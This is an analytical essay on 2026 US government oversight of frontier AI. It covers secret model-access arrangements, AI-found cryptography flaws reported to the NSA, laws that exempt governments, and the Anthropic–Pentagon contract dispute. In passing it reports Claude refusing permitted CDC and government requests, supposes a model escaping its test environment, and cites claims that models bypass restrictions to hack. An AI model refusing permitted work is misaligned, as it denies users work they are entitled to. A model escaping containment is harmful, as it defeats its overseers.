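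The legal basis looks thin. When asked for the legal authority behind the framework and GOLD EAGLE, the government pointed to a draft of an executive order from nine days before Trump signed the final version. The draft includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch. That advice may contain a good argument, but outsiders can't check it. The index also lists no document described as terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE.

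Two of the exemptions are hard to reconcile with what officials had done earlier. Exemption 1 protects properly classified information, yet in August the White House had acknowledged that the framework was not classified. Officials may have classified it since, or the August statement may have been imprecise. Exemption 5 protects internal government advice and deliberation, but American courts have generally not let agencies use it to hide rules they already apply, and officials had gone through the framework's text with the companies that were to follow it.

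The case for keeping customer lists secret is stronger. A list of the banks and power companies that use a hacking model could help a spy choose targets, and competing vendors would want it too. Officials could still publish their criteria for choosing partners and how many they approved and rejected.

Bot Mutiny found no ruling on these exemptions in the case documents as of 6 November, and none appears to have followed by early December.

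### The cryptography disclosures

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made a more public commitment by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which set out voluntary safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. By then the companies were also in talks with officials, which the public did not learn about until December.

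Much of the internet relies on cryptography, mathematical methods that keep data secret and prove who sent it. Many systems are secure only because certain problems take too long to solve, so a mathematical shortcut can weaken them without anyone breaking into a computer. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two advances its researchers had made with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

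The later findings did concern cryptography in use. On 2 December the ONCD, the NSA and CISA announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, in a separate notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that Reuters could not reconcile the two statements.

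Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates. The newer post-quantum standards are unaffected, and both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027.

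*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report of 3 December, which said the NSA had asked both companies weeks earlier to stop this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. At the time, neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied this. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request to pause, and adds that Google had made similar disclosures to a lesser extent. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied. The joint statement announced no pause, and in it the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

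There were good reasons to tell the government first. Publishing a method of attack before anyone had replaced the vulnerable systems would have helped criminals and foreign spies, and the NSA has some of the world's best cryptographers to check the work. But the NSA also breaks other people's codes. If only a team the agency monitored continued the research, the agency would know more about the weaknesses than almost anyone who depends on the affected systems, including foreign governments and American journalists protecting their sources.

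There is no public evidence that the NSA has exploited the findings. In its warning, the agency also urged everyone to move quickly to standards without these weaknesses. It would more likely have stayed quiet if it wanted to preserve secret access to the world's messages.

The secrecy harmed people outside the arrangement. Operators of encrypted systems still do not know whether the flaws affect them. Bitcoin, whose ownership records depend on cryptographic signatures, fell by more than a quarter between the Tuesday and Saturday of that week. The rumours were much worse than anything the companies had found. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes Saturday's coordinated statements as an attempt to restore calm after warnings that had confused even security experts.

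### A licensing system or an emergency response

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and VandeHei's reporting suggests that the government has been granting or refusing companies permission to sell their models. VandeHei writes that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. If he is right, the disclaimer in section 3(c) describes the order accurately but is a poor description of what the government does in practice.

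Critics also think the system is arbitrary. In its motion for an injunction, Protect Democracy (2026) argued that the executive had asserted new, undisclosed authority over frontier models. The group notes that the administration has retaliated against AI companies over limits on the use of their technology, a reference to disputes such as the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic then had 90 minutes to comply with an unprecedented directive while OpenAI negotiated, as one would expect if officials were punishing a company they disliked.

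But timing could explain the difference more simply. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were already available when the government intervened, so any delay gave people who might misuse them more time to do so. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6 generally, so it could agree to hold the model back. Two cases aren't enough to separate favouritism from timing. The withheld messages might help by showing whether officials cleared a customer for one company's model but not another's.

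The danger was real too. In June, a group of allied intelligence agencies warned that attacks with frontier AI were months away, not years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. VandeHei likens the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime but calls it "smart, proactive thinking", because he thinks only the NSA has the staff and skill to test the strongest models and handle an encryption crisis. The government also gave way fairly quickly in the cases that became public. Commerce lifted its controls after 18 days, and GPT-5.6 came out within weeks.

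Improvisation is a good explanation for June, when officials faced a new kind of product with no procedure for dealing with it.

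## AI laws that exempt the governments that write them

Many AI laws exempt the government, so an agency can lawfully do things that would be illegal for a company. This is true even of laws that legislators spent years writing. Some name the agencies that don't have to comply. Others apply only to companies, or only to a "person", a word that American courts don't normally read as including the government.

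A self-exempting rule binds others but not the body that makes or enforces it, for conduct of the same kind and risk. For example, a government might ban private hacking with AI but let its own police hack with the same model. Ministries don't pay tax on company profits, but that tax isn't self-exempting because ministries make no profit. Exemptions in AI laws usually benefit police and intelligence officers and seldom the legislators themselves, but these officers answer to ministers who often drafted the bill.

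### Why rulers should live under their own rules

The English philosopher John Locke gave the classic objection to such exemptions in section 143 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He wrote that people who both make and execute the laws may "exempt themselves from obedience to the laws they make" and bend the law to their own advantage. His remedy was an assembly that makes laws and then disperses, so that its members have to live under what they passed. This suits a parliament that meets for a few weeks a year, but it does little to constrain an intelligence agency that operates continuously.

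Federalist No. 57, the 1788 essay usually credited to James Madison, argued that one reason to trust the new House of Representatives was that its members could "make no law which will not have its full operation on themselves" and their friends. This was too hopeful, because Congress exempted itself from much of the employment law it imposed on private firms until it passed the Congressional Accountability Act in 1995.

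The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that the chief protection against oppressive law is that rules apply to the people who write and enforce them, and that nobody can grant exceptions. Under those conditions, lawmakers are unlikely to forbid much that people reasonably want to do. Hayek did allow exceptions that follow from another general rule.

James Buchanan and Roger Congleton turned the idea into a proposal for constitutions in *Politics by Principle, Not Interest* (1998). They model politics as a game in which a majority picks whichever policy favours its own members, and they would allow only policies that treat everyone alike. Suppose that officials are deciding who may use an AI tool that reads other people's messages, and that the choices have these invented values:

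| Who may use the tool | Value to officials | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody | 2 | 2 |
| Only officials | 5 | −6 |
| Only the public | −6 | 5 |

If officials can freely choose who may use the tool, they reserve it for themselves, and the total is −1. If they must allow it for everyone or nobody, they choose nobody, and the total rises to 4, even though they are just as selfish as before.

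Requiring laws to apply to everyone can also leave the public worse off. Suppose instead that a ban on everyone is worth 10 to the public but leaves officials worse off by 1, because the police lose a useful tool. Officials who can pass only general rules will then pass no ban. If a ban that exempted the police were worth 8 to the public, the public would be far better off with that ban than with none. General laws are a good default, but an absolute requirement could prevent a country from passing some safety laws.

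### When an exemption is justified

Most people accept that an ambulance may break the speed limit. In Britain, section 87 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 exempts ambulances, fire engines and police cars from the limit, but only when obeying it would probably hinder the job. A paramedic driving an ambulance to lunch must obey the limit. Prosecutors can charge a driver who speeds recklessly to an emergency, and a court, not the ambulance service, decides the case.

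Armed police are a harder case because exempt officers can kill people with their weapons. Britain bans private ownership of most handguns and arms only a minority of its officers, after special training. In England and Wales, a police force must refer a fatal shooting by its officers to the Independent Office for Police Conduct, which can investigate it without the force's help.

A US federal appeals court set a limit on this reasoning in *Silveira v. Lockyer* (2002). It let California exempt serving police officers from its ban on assault weapons but struck down a similar exemption for retired officers. Retired officers have no more public duties than other private citizens, so the court found no good reason to treat them differently.

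These cases suggest three conditions for a justified exemption. The exempt body must have a distinct public task that the rule would obstruct, and the exemption must cover only that task. Another safeguard, such as training or a warrant, must replace the protection that people lose. Someone outside the exempt body must also be able to review its actions and punish abuse, because otherwise the body itself decides whether it has met the other two conditions.

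### Laws that leave the state out of scope

Deborah Cheverton surveyed AI regulation for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, in *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* (2025). Cheverton writes that the broadest and strongest civilian frameworks specifically exclude military and related uses. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the leading example.

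Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act leaves EU countries' powers over national security unaffected. It also exempts AI systems that are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". The exemption therefore covers a company that builds a profiling system solely for a spy agency, as well as the agency itself.

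The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. According to the Act's preamble, a system that moves from intelligence work to ordinary policing, even temporarily, comes under the Act. But the national authorities that enforce the Act would struggle to detect such a change inside a classified programme. The exemption covers AI systems, not the Act's separate duties for makers of general-purpose models, so a developer that sells its model to the European public must still meet those duties, whatever its military customers do with it.

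Defence and intelligence are distinct public tasks, so Article 2(3) meets the first condition. The article provides no substitute safeguard or reviewer. The preamble refers to international law for military uses and to national law for other exempt uses, so people's protection depends on what their own parliament has enacted.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024 that is nearly the reverse of a self-exempting rule. Countries that join must apply it to public authorities and to private firms acting for them, and have more choice about how to deal with everyone else. But the convention does not cover national defence, and a country need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect human rights law and democratic institutions.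 This is better than Article 2(3), which includes no such understanding, although the convention does not make any outside body responsible for checking.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The measures exempt companies and research institutes that use the technology only internally. They also don't apply to a police bureau that uses a model to sort reports on dissidents, because the bureau isn't offering a service to the public.

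The exemption in China's measures also covers businesses, such as a shoe factory that uses a model for its accounts. It still suits officials, because the measures restrict what the public can get from a model, including political content, without limiting how the state uses models on the public.

### Exceptions inside a ban

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain uses of AI, and most of these bans have applied to public bodies as well as companies since February 2025. One prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes.

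Even then, an EU country must pass a law that permits the practice. The police must assess the effect on people's rights, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police can start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours, but if they are refused, they must stop and delete the results. They must also notify national regulators of each use. This is by far the best exemption in the Act, and on paper it meets all three conditions.

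The weak point is how little the public can learn about police use of live recognition. The police must register the system in an EU database, but entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that only the European Commission and national supervisors can read. Publishing an entry would tell residents that their police force owns such a system without revealing where the cameras are. Secrecy makes sense for an operation, since a kidnapper shouldn't know that the police are scanning a station for him, but the register describes only the systems. The Commission must, however, publish yearly figures on how often the police use live recognition.

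Another exception in Article 5 has fewer conditions. The Act forbids using faces and other bodily data to infer a person's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, but the ban doesn't cover categorising biometric data "in the area of law enforcement". The preamble gives the seemingly harmless example of sorting images by hair or eye colour. The article itself doesn't limit the police to such uses or require a judge's approval, though a court might well read the exception narrowly, in line with the preamble.

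Penalty rules can also exempt governments in practice. A company that breaks an Article 5 ban in the EU AI Act risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But Article 99 lets each member state decide how far its own public bodies can be fined, so a government could be bound by the ban and still exempt its police from fines.

### Waivers that agencies grant themselves

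In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, writes the main rules on how federal agencies use AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their likely impact, monitor them, and give people a way to appeal.

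An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. The Privacy Act of 1974 similarly lets agency heads exempt some of their own record systems from parts of the law.

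The written finding is useful because an official who knows that OMB will read it may be more careful. But the chief AI officer works for the agency that wants to use the system, and OMB reports to the president who appointed the agency's head. Nobody outside the executive branch has to agree, whereas in Europe a police force that wants to use live facial recognition has to persuade a judge.

M-25-21 also exempts AI in national security systems. Federal law defines these broadly to include systems for intelligence, code-breaking and military command, other systems critical to military or intelligence missions, and classified systems. The agency that runs a system usually decides whether it fits the definition.

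The exclusion is older than the Trump administration. In late 2023, Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations* criticised President Biden's AI order and a draft OMB policy for creating a "two-tiered approach". The article argued that the exclusion covered significant parts of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, whose work directly affects people inside the country. Homeland Security already used secret algorithms to select travellers for extra scrutiny, and had signed a $3.4 million contract for software to rate social media accounts for supposed sympathy with terrorists.

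Their best evidence is a 2017 review by the department's own inspector general, which found that the department had run five pilot programmes for monitoring social media without measuring whether they worked. The budget office's minimum practices require that kind of testing. The review doesn't prove that a binding rule would have produced better programmes, since an agency can comply with a rule badly. It does show that secrecy, besides keeping good tools from the enemy, hid some that had no known value. Just Security proposed the same baseline for every agency, with narrow, public modifications where a specific security need required them.

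### State laws that give way to federal contracts

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The law does not apply to the extent that it "strictly" conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the federal government's lawful activity.

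California gains nothing from SB 53's exemption for federal contracts, so the law isn't self-exempting in the way a federal law would be. Part of the clause only restates the constitutional rule that a state can't regulate the federal government directly. But it also covers contracts, which the public may never see, whereas Congress has to pass laws in public.

The word "strictly" keeps the clause fairly narrow. A developer can't skip its safety plan because the Pentagon would find publication inconvenient. But if a model escapes its test environment during classified work, and the contract forbids the company to tell outsiders, the company can't obey both the contract and the 15-day rule, so California's rule doesn't apply. Federal officials could therefore remove a state's reporting duty by adding a secrecy term to a contract, without anyone in California knowing.

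### Exemption by silence

American judges presume that the word "person" in a federal statute doesn't include the government. The Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). Return Mail had accused the Postal Service of infringing its patent on a method of handling undeliverable mail. The Postal Service asked the patent office to cancel the patent under a procedure open to any "person" other than the owner. The Court ruled 6–3 that a federal agency was not a person and couldn't use the procedure.

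The Court relied partly on the Dictionary Act, in which Congress defined "person" to include companies, associations and individuals but did not mention governments. Text or context can overcome the presumption by showing that Congress meant to include the state. The presumption hurt the government in this case because it wanted to use the procedure, but it helps the government when a law prohibits a "person" from doing something.

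Judges don't always exempt the government from laws written in general terms. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), federal agents had tapped the telephones of alcohol smugglers, although a 1934 law provided that "no person" could intercept a message and reveal its contents without the sender's permission. The government argued that the law didn't cover its agents. The Court disagreed, because Congress had written the ban to protect privacy. It accepted that a general law wouldn't apply to officers where including them would be absurd, such as a speed limit for a police officer chasing a criminal or for a fire engine on its way to a fire.

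The two cases leave the public unsure whether "no person" includes government officials. An official has to predict whether judges will give more weight to a presumption or to the purpose of the law, and he will naturally prefer the reading that leaves him free until a court says otherwise.

Congress can make a law apply to government agencies by defining "person" to include them. The Atomic Energy Act does this for every agency except the one in charge of nuclear weapons, so its ban on making those weapons covers most of the government. Recent AI bills have been less explicit. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill whose text is on Congress.wiki, provides that "no person may deploy" an advanced AI system in interstate or foreign commerce without complying with the bill's disclosure duties. An intelligence agency that runs its own model on its own computers could argue that it isn't a person and isn't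 engaged in commerce. The minimum fine of $1 million a day would also do little to deter it, because a federal agency that pays a federal fine moves money between accounts of the same government.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently forbid superintelligent AI. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold such systems would need a charter from the department. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

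Sanders and Casar summarize *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* as providing that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence, which, read naturally, includes the Pentagon. But a court would apply the text of the bill, which places the prohibition on a "person". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) paraphrases the text as saying that no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "precursor" trait, such as the ability to automate AI research. Unless the bill's definitions or context show that agencies are persons, the presumption from *Return Mail* would leave them free to develop, possess, fund and deploy such systems.

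Much of the context suggests that the sponsors had companies in mind. Their proposal would punish entities with "the corporate death penalty", which cannot be applied to the Department of Defense. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes duties for firms to submit plans before development and to get approval before public deployment, a step that a secret military system would never reach. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from three weeks earlier, gives the aim as stopping "AI oligarchs".

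The purpose of the bill suggests the opposite. Its sponsors want to prevent machines that humans can't control, and such a machine is no safer in a government laboratory. The bill would also make it American policy to seek worldwide agreements against superintelligence. Other governments would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that bound their armies while American agencies remained free to build superintelligence at home. A judge who followed *Nardone* could give weight to these points, although judges are reluctant to find that Congress made the government subject to criminal law without saying so.

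The consequences could be immediate. Reason notes that, according to the bill's sponsors, today's models already have two of the listed traits, because they can bypass restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research. By June, the NSA was using such a model, Anthropic's Mythos. If agencies are not persons, the bill would make it a crime for Anthropic to possess Mythos but let the NSA keep using any copy it held. The agency couldn't easily get a better model, because the ban would still apply to its suppliers. The exemption in Article 2(3) of the EU Act, by contrast, covers contractors as well as the state. A government with enough staff and computers of its own could continue developing such models, and it would have no private rivals.

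Sanders and Casar compare their prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison may fit better than they intended, because the Atomic Energy Act also reserves the weapons for the state. That arrangement makes some sense for a bomb, which its owner can control, but very little for a machine that the bill's sponsors expect nobody to control.

The summary's second definition of superintelligence covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". In its only example, the government is the victim. The general wording would cover a president who used such a system to disempower everyone else, but only if the ban applied to him.

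The wording this bill passes on to later bills matters more than whether it becomes law. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported in September that it faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. According to Reason, Casar said in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress. A shorter bill would give judges less context for interpreting it. If it also began with "no person", a government laboratory could be the only place where that research remained lawful.

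### The defence of exemptions

The most common argument for these exemptions is the need for secrecy. A register of military AI would show an enemy what to attack, and Cheverton argues that even listing the commercial models underneath secret tools could help an adversary who gained access to the register. Her paper is written for the defence community and sponsored by PrimerAI, which sells AI software to defence customers, but the risk is real. It justifies keeping the register closed, but not going without one, and the EU already has a closed register for the police. A judge with a security clearance can also review a system that the public can't see.

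The EU has a defence for its exemption that other lawmakers lack. Under Article 4(2) of its founding treaty, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State", so the EU couldn't have regulated spy agencies. On this view, Article 2(3) of the AI Act reflects the limit of the EU's power and isn't a favour to anyone. This defence is good for the agencies themselves but weaker for their suppliers, because the EU routinely regulates what companies sell in Europe, and its top court has held that governments can't remove companies from EU law just by citing national security. The countries that benefit from Article 2(3) also voted on its wording in the EU's Council of ministers.

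Defenders add that exempt agencies still have to obey other laws. Cheverton notes that the law of armed conflict covers military AI in operations, as it does other weapons. Constitutions and human rights treaties also bind intelligence services. But these laws mostly help after the harm is done, and they depend on the victim knowing about it. If a secret system wrongly marks a woman as a security risk, she may know only that she keeps missing flights. An AI law can require testing before the system marks anyone, and the exemption removes that protection.

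Cheverton also thinks civilian rules affect exempt military AI, because armies buy much of the same technology as everyone else. If civilian law requires a developer to make a safer model, the army gets the safer model too. She sees this as a possible disadvantage for defence, but it also gives the public some protection. That protection is limited because a developer can remove the safety filters for one customer. Whether it does depends on what the government asks for and what the company will agree to in the contract.

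## Safety limits in government contracts

When no statute limits how an agency uses AI, most of the remaining limits come from the developer's usage policy, which the agency accepts by contract. A school or shop must also follow many other rules, but for an intelligence agency exempt from AI laws, the usage policy may be the only rule written specifically for AI.

Safety limits in a contract protect the public only indirectly. The parties are the agency, the developer and often a contractor in between, so a person the agency spied on in breach of the contract normally couldn't sue under it. The developer might be able to sue, but American law generally lets a contractor claim money from the federal government, not a court order to make it comply. The developer would also have to find out about the breach.

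### Different rules for government customers

In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses of its models from its usage policy. It kept its bans on developing weapons and harming people, and said that some national security work fitted its mission. No one outside the company had to approve the change.

Anthropic kept its general rules but made exceptions for some government users. In June 2024, its *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced that selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns. In 2025 the company introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. The Defense Department accessed these models through partner companies.

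The best account of those terms is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which she issued on 27 August in a federal court in California, where Anthropic had sued the department. By January 2026 the department's version of the policy allowed offensive cyber operations, intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks its targets without a human decision.

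Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two bans. Claude Gov lacks the filters that can block requests to the commercial version, and has only a monitor that records risk scores Anthropic can't see. Lin calls the policy "a purely contractual limit". If officials had asked Claude Gov to sort through millions of Americans' messages, it might have refused because of its training, but Anthropic would not have known about the request.

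There are good reasons to write separate rules for governments. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until the company and its partners fixed the problem. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* describes law enforcement agencies that felt stifled by the company's limits on surveillance. Almost everyone wants the model to help with the CDC's work, but the law enforcement complaint is harder to judge without knowing whom the agencies wanted to watch.

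Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company sign contracts that tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers, if the company judges the remaining safeguards adequate. In effect, the company selling the product decides whether to waive its own restrictions.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to put Claude on its internal platform, GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use the model for all lawful purposes. On 9 January 2026 the department made this general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy signed by Secretary Pete Hegseth, it told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services (Department of War, 2026). One heading in the memorandum reads "Out with Utopian Idealism,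 In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to run weapons alone, an objection that could disappear as models improve. He opposed mass surveillance because AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address", a problem that better models would make worse. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

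On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were "understandable" and that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". He then gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If they refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was essential.

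Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The formal letters are dated 3 March. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the department had never before designated an American company a supply chain risk.

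### How much the law already allows

A promise to use a model only lawfully adds little, because the department has to obey the law anyway. The promise protects people only from what the law forbids, and American law restricts gathering information far more than analyzing it. Officers usually need a warrant to tap a phone but not to read public posts, and agencies also buy personal data from commercial brokers.

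For a long time, the cost of labour limited surveillance in ways the law did not. Suppose 1,000 analysts can each compile ten personal files a day from public and purchased records. They would need 26,000 days, or 71 years, to cover roughly 260 million American adults. An AI system that compiled a million files a day would finish in under nine months. If each record is lawful to hold and no rule limits how many an agency may combine, the whole project could count as "any lawful use".

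Government lawyers are also the first to judge what is lawful, often in secret, and a court can correct them only if somebody learns enough to sue. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, makes this point in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a personal post on the blog Windows on Theory. He notes that the public might never have heard of the NSA's overreach without Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked its files in 2013.

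No treaty or federal statute bans autonomous weapons outright. The main American rule is a Defense Department directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department can rewrite it. If a contract defines its limits by reference to the law, those limits therefore change whenever the law does, without the supplier's consent. Naming a forbidden use in the contract prevents this, because both sides would have to agree to lift the ban.

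### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two statutes. The company won a preliminary injunction the same month in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (*Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*). In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the risk of financial harm to one company against the risk of courts managing military procurement during a war. The two courts also reached opposite final rulings.

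| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10, on buying national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Whether the statute covers the risk | No | Yes |
| Whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond | No | Yes |
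| Result | Anthropic won almost every claim | Anthropic lost, 2–1 |

Judge Lin thought the security rationale was an afterthought. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. The department's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned of hidden backdoors. The government later backed away from that warning, because Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once it is on the department's systems. On 4 March, the day after the designation was dated, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "we are very close here". Agencies including the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, were soon working with Anthropic on Mythos.

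The D.C. Circuit was more concerned with the next model than with the one already installed. At the hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said that AI would be totally different in three months and that everyone knew the department would need the newer version (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to his majority opinion, restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to block work that the department considered authorised.

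The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In an extract published in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas points out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025 while the department gave it a $200 million contract. The department acted only when the negotiations failed. This is a strong point about motive, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop defence contractors from using Claude in their unrelated business. Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, dissented because she thought the 2018 law did not authorise it.

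For now the department may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Lin struck down the broader ban on doing business with Anthropic, and Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse expects them to agree, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Frazier faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026).

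A safety restriction trained into a model is harder for a customer to ignore than one written into a contract. But in its September ruling, the court treated trained restrictions as part of the evidence that Claude was a security risk, so the more effective kind of limit now carries the greater legal risk for the supplier.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department hours after the break with Anthropic. Barak describes the limits in Windows on Theory. The department will not use OpenAI's models to direct lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, including by analysing commercially available data. For now, OpenAI will not work with the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, and OpenAI's leaders have promised to announce any change. The agreement doesn't rule out mass surveillance of foreigners, and it doesn't cover domestic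 agencies such as the FBI.

As written, OpenAI's limits are close to the two bans that had just led the department to expel Anthropic. The January memorandum, which required "any lawful use" in every AI contract, may explain why the department treated the companies differently. OpenAI's limits probably record a shared understanding of what the law already excludes, while Anthropic wanted its bans to hold whatever the law allowed. If so, the department gave up very few uses that it considered lawful in its agreement with OpenAI.

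In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's technical safeguards "safety theater". He had just lost the contract to OpenAI and had not seen the safeguards working. Barak agrees that the contract's wording is not the real test. He puts more weight on OpenAI's right to run its own safety systems and station its engineers with the customer, which would give it a better chance of noticing a breach than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. But no one will know whether the department will tolerate those systems until they block something it wants to do. If it objects, it can cite a court ruling from September.

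### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations, and there is a serious argument behind the accusation. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a war, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. If one company can forbid surveillance, another can refuse to help defend an ally because its owner dislikes the ally's government. Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary of war must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

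The practical version of the argument is stronger. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. A commander under missile attack can't wait for a supplier's permission. Anthropic presumably meant the exception as a concession, but unlike a fixed ban, it would have given a private firm a say in individual operations.

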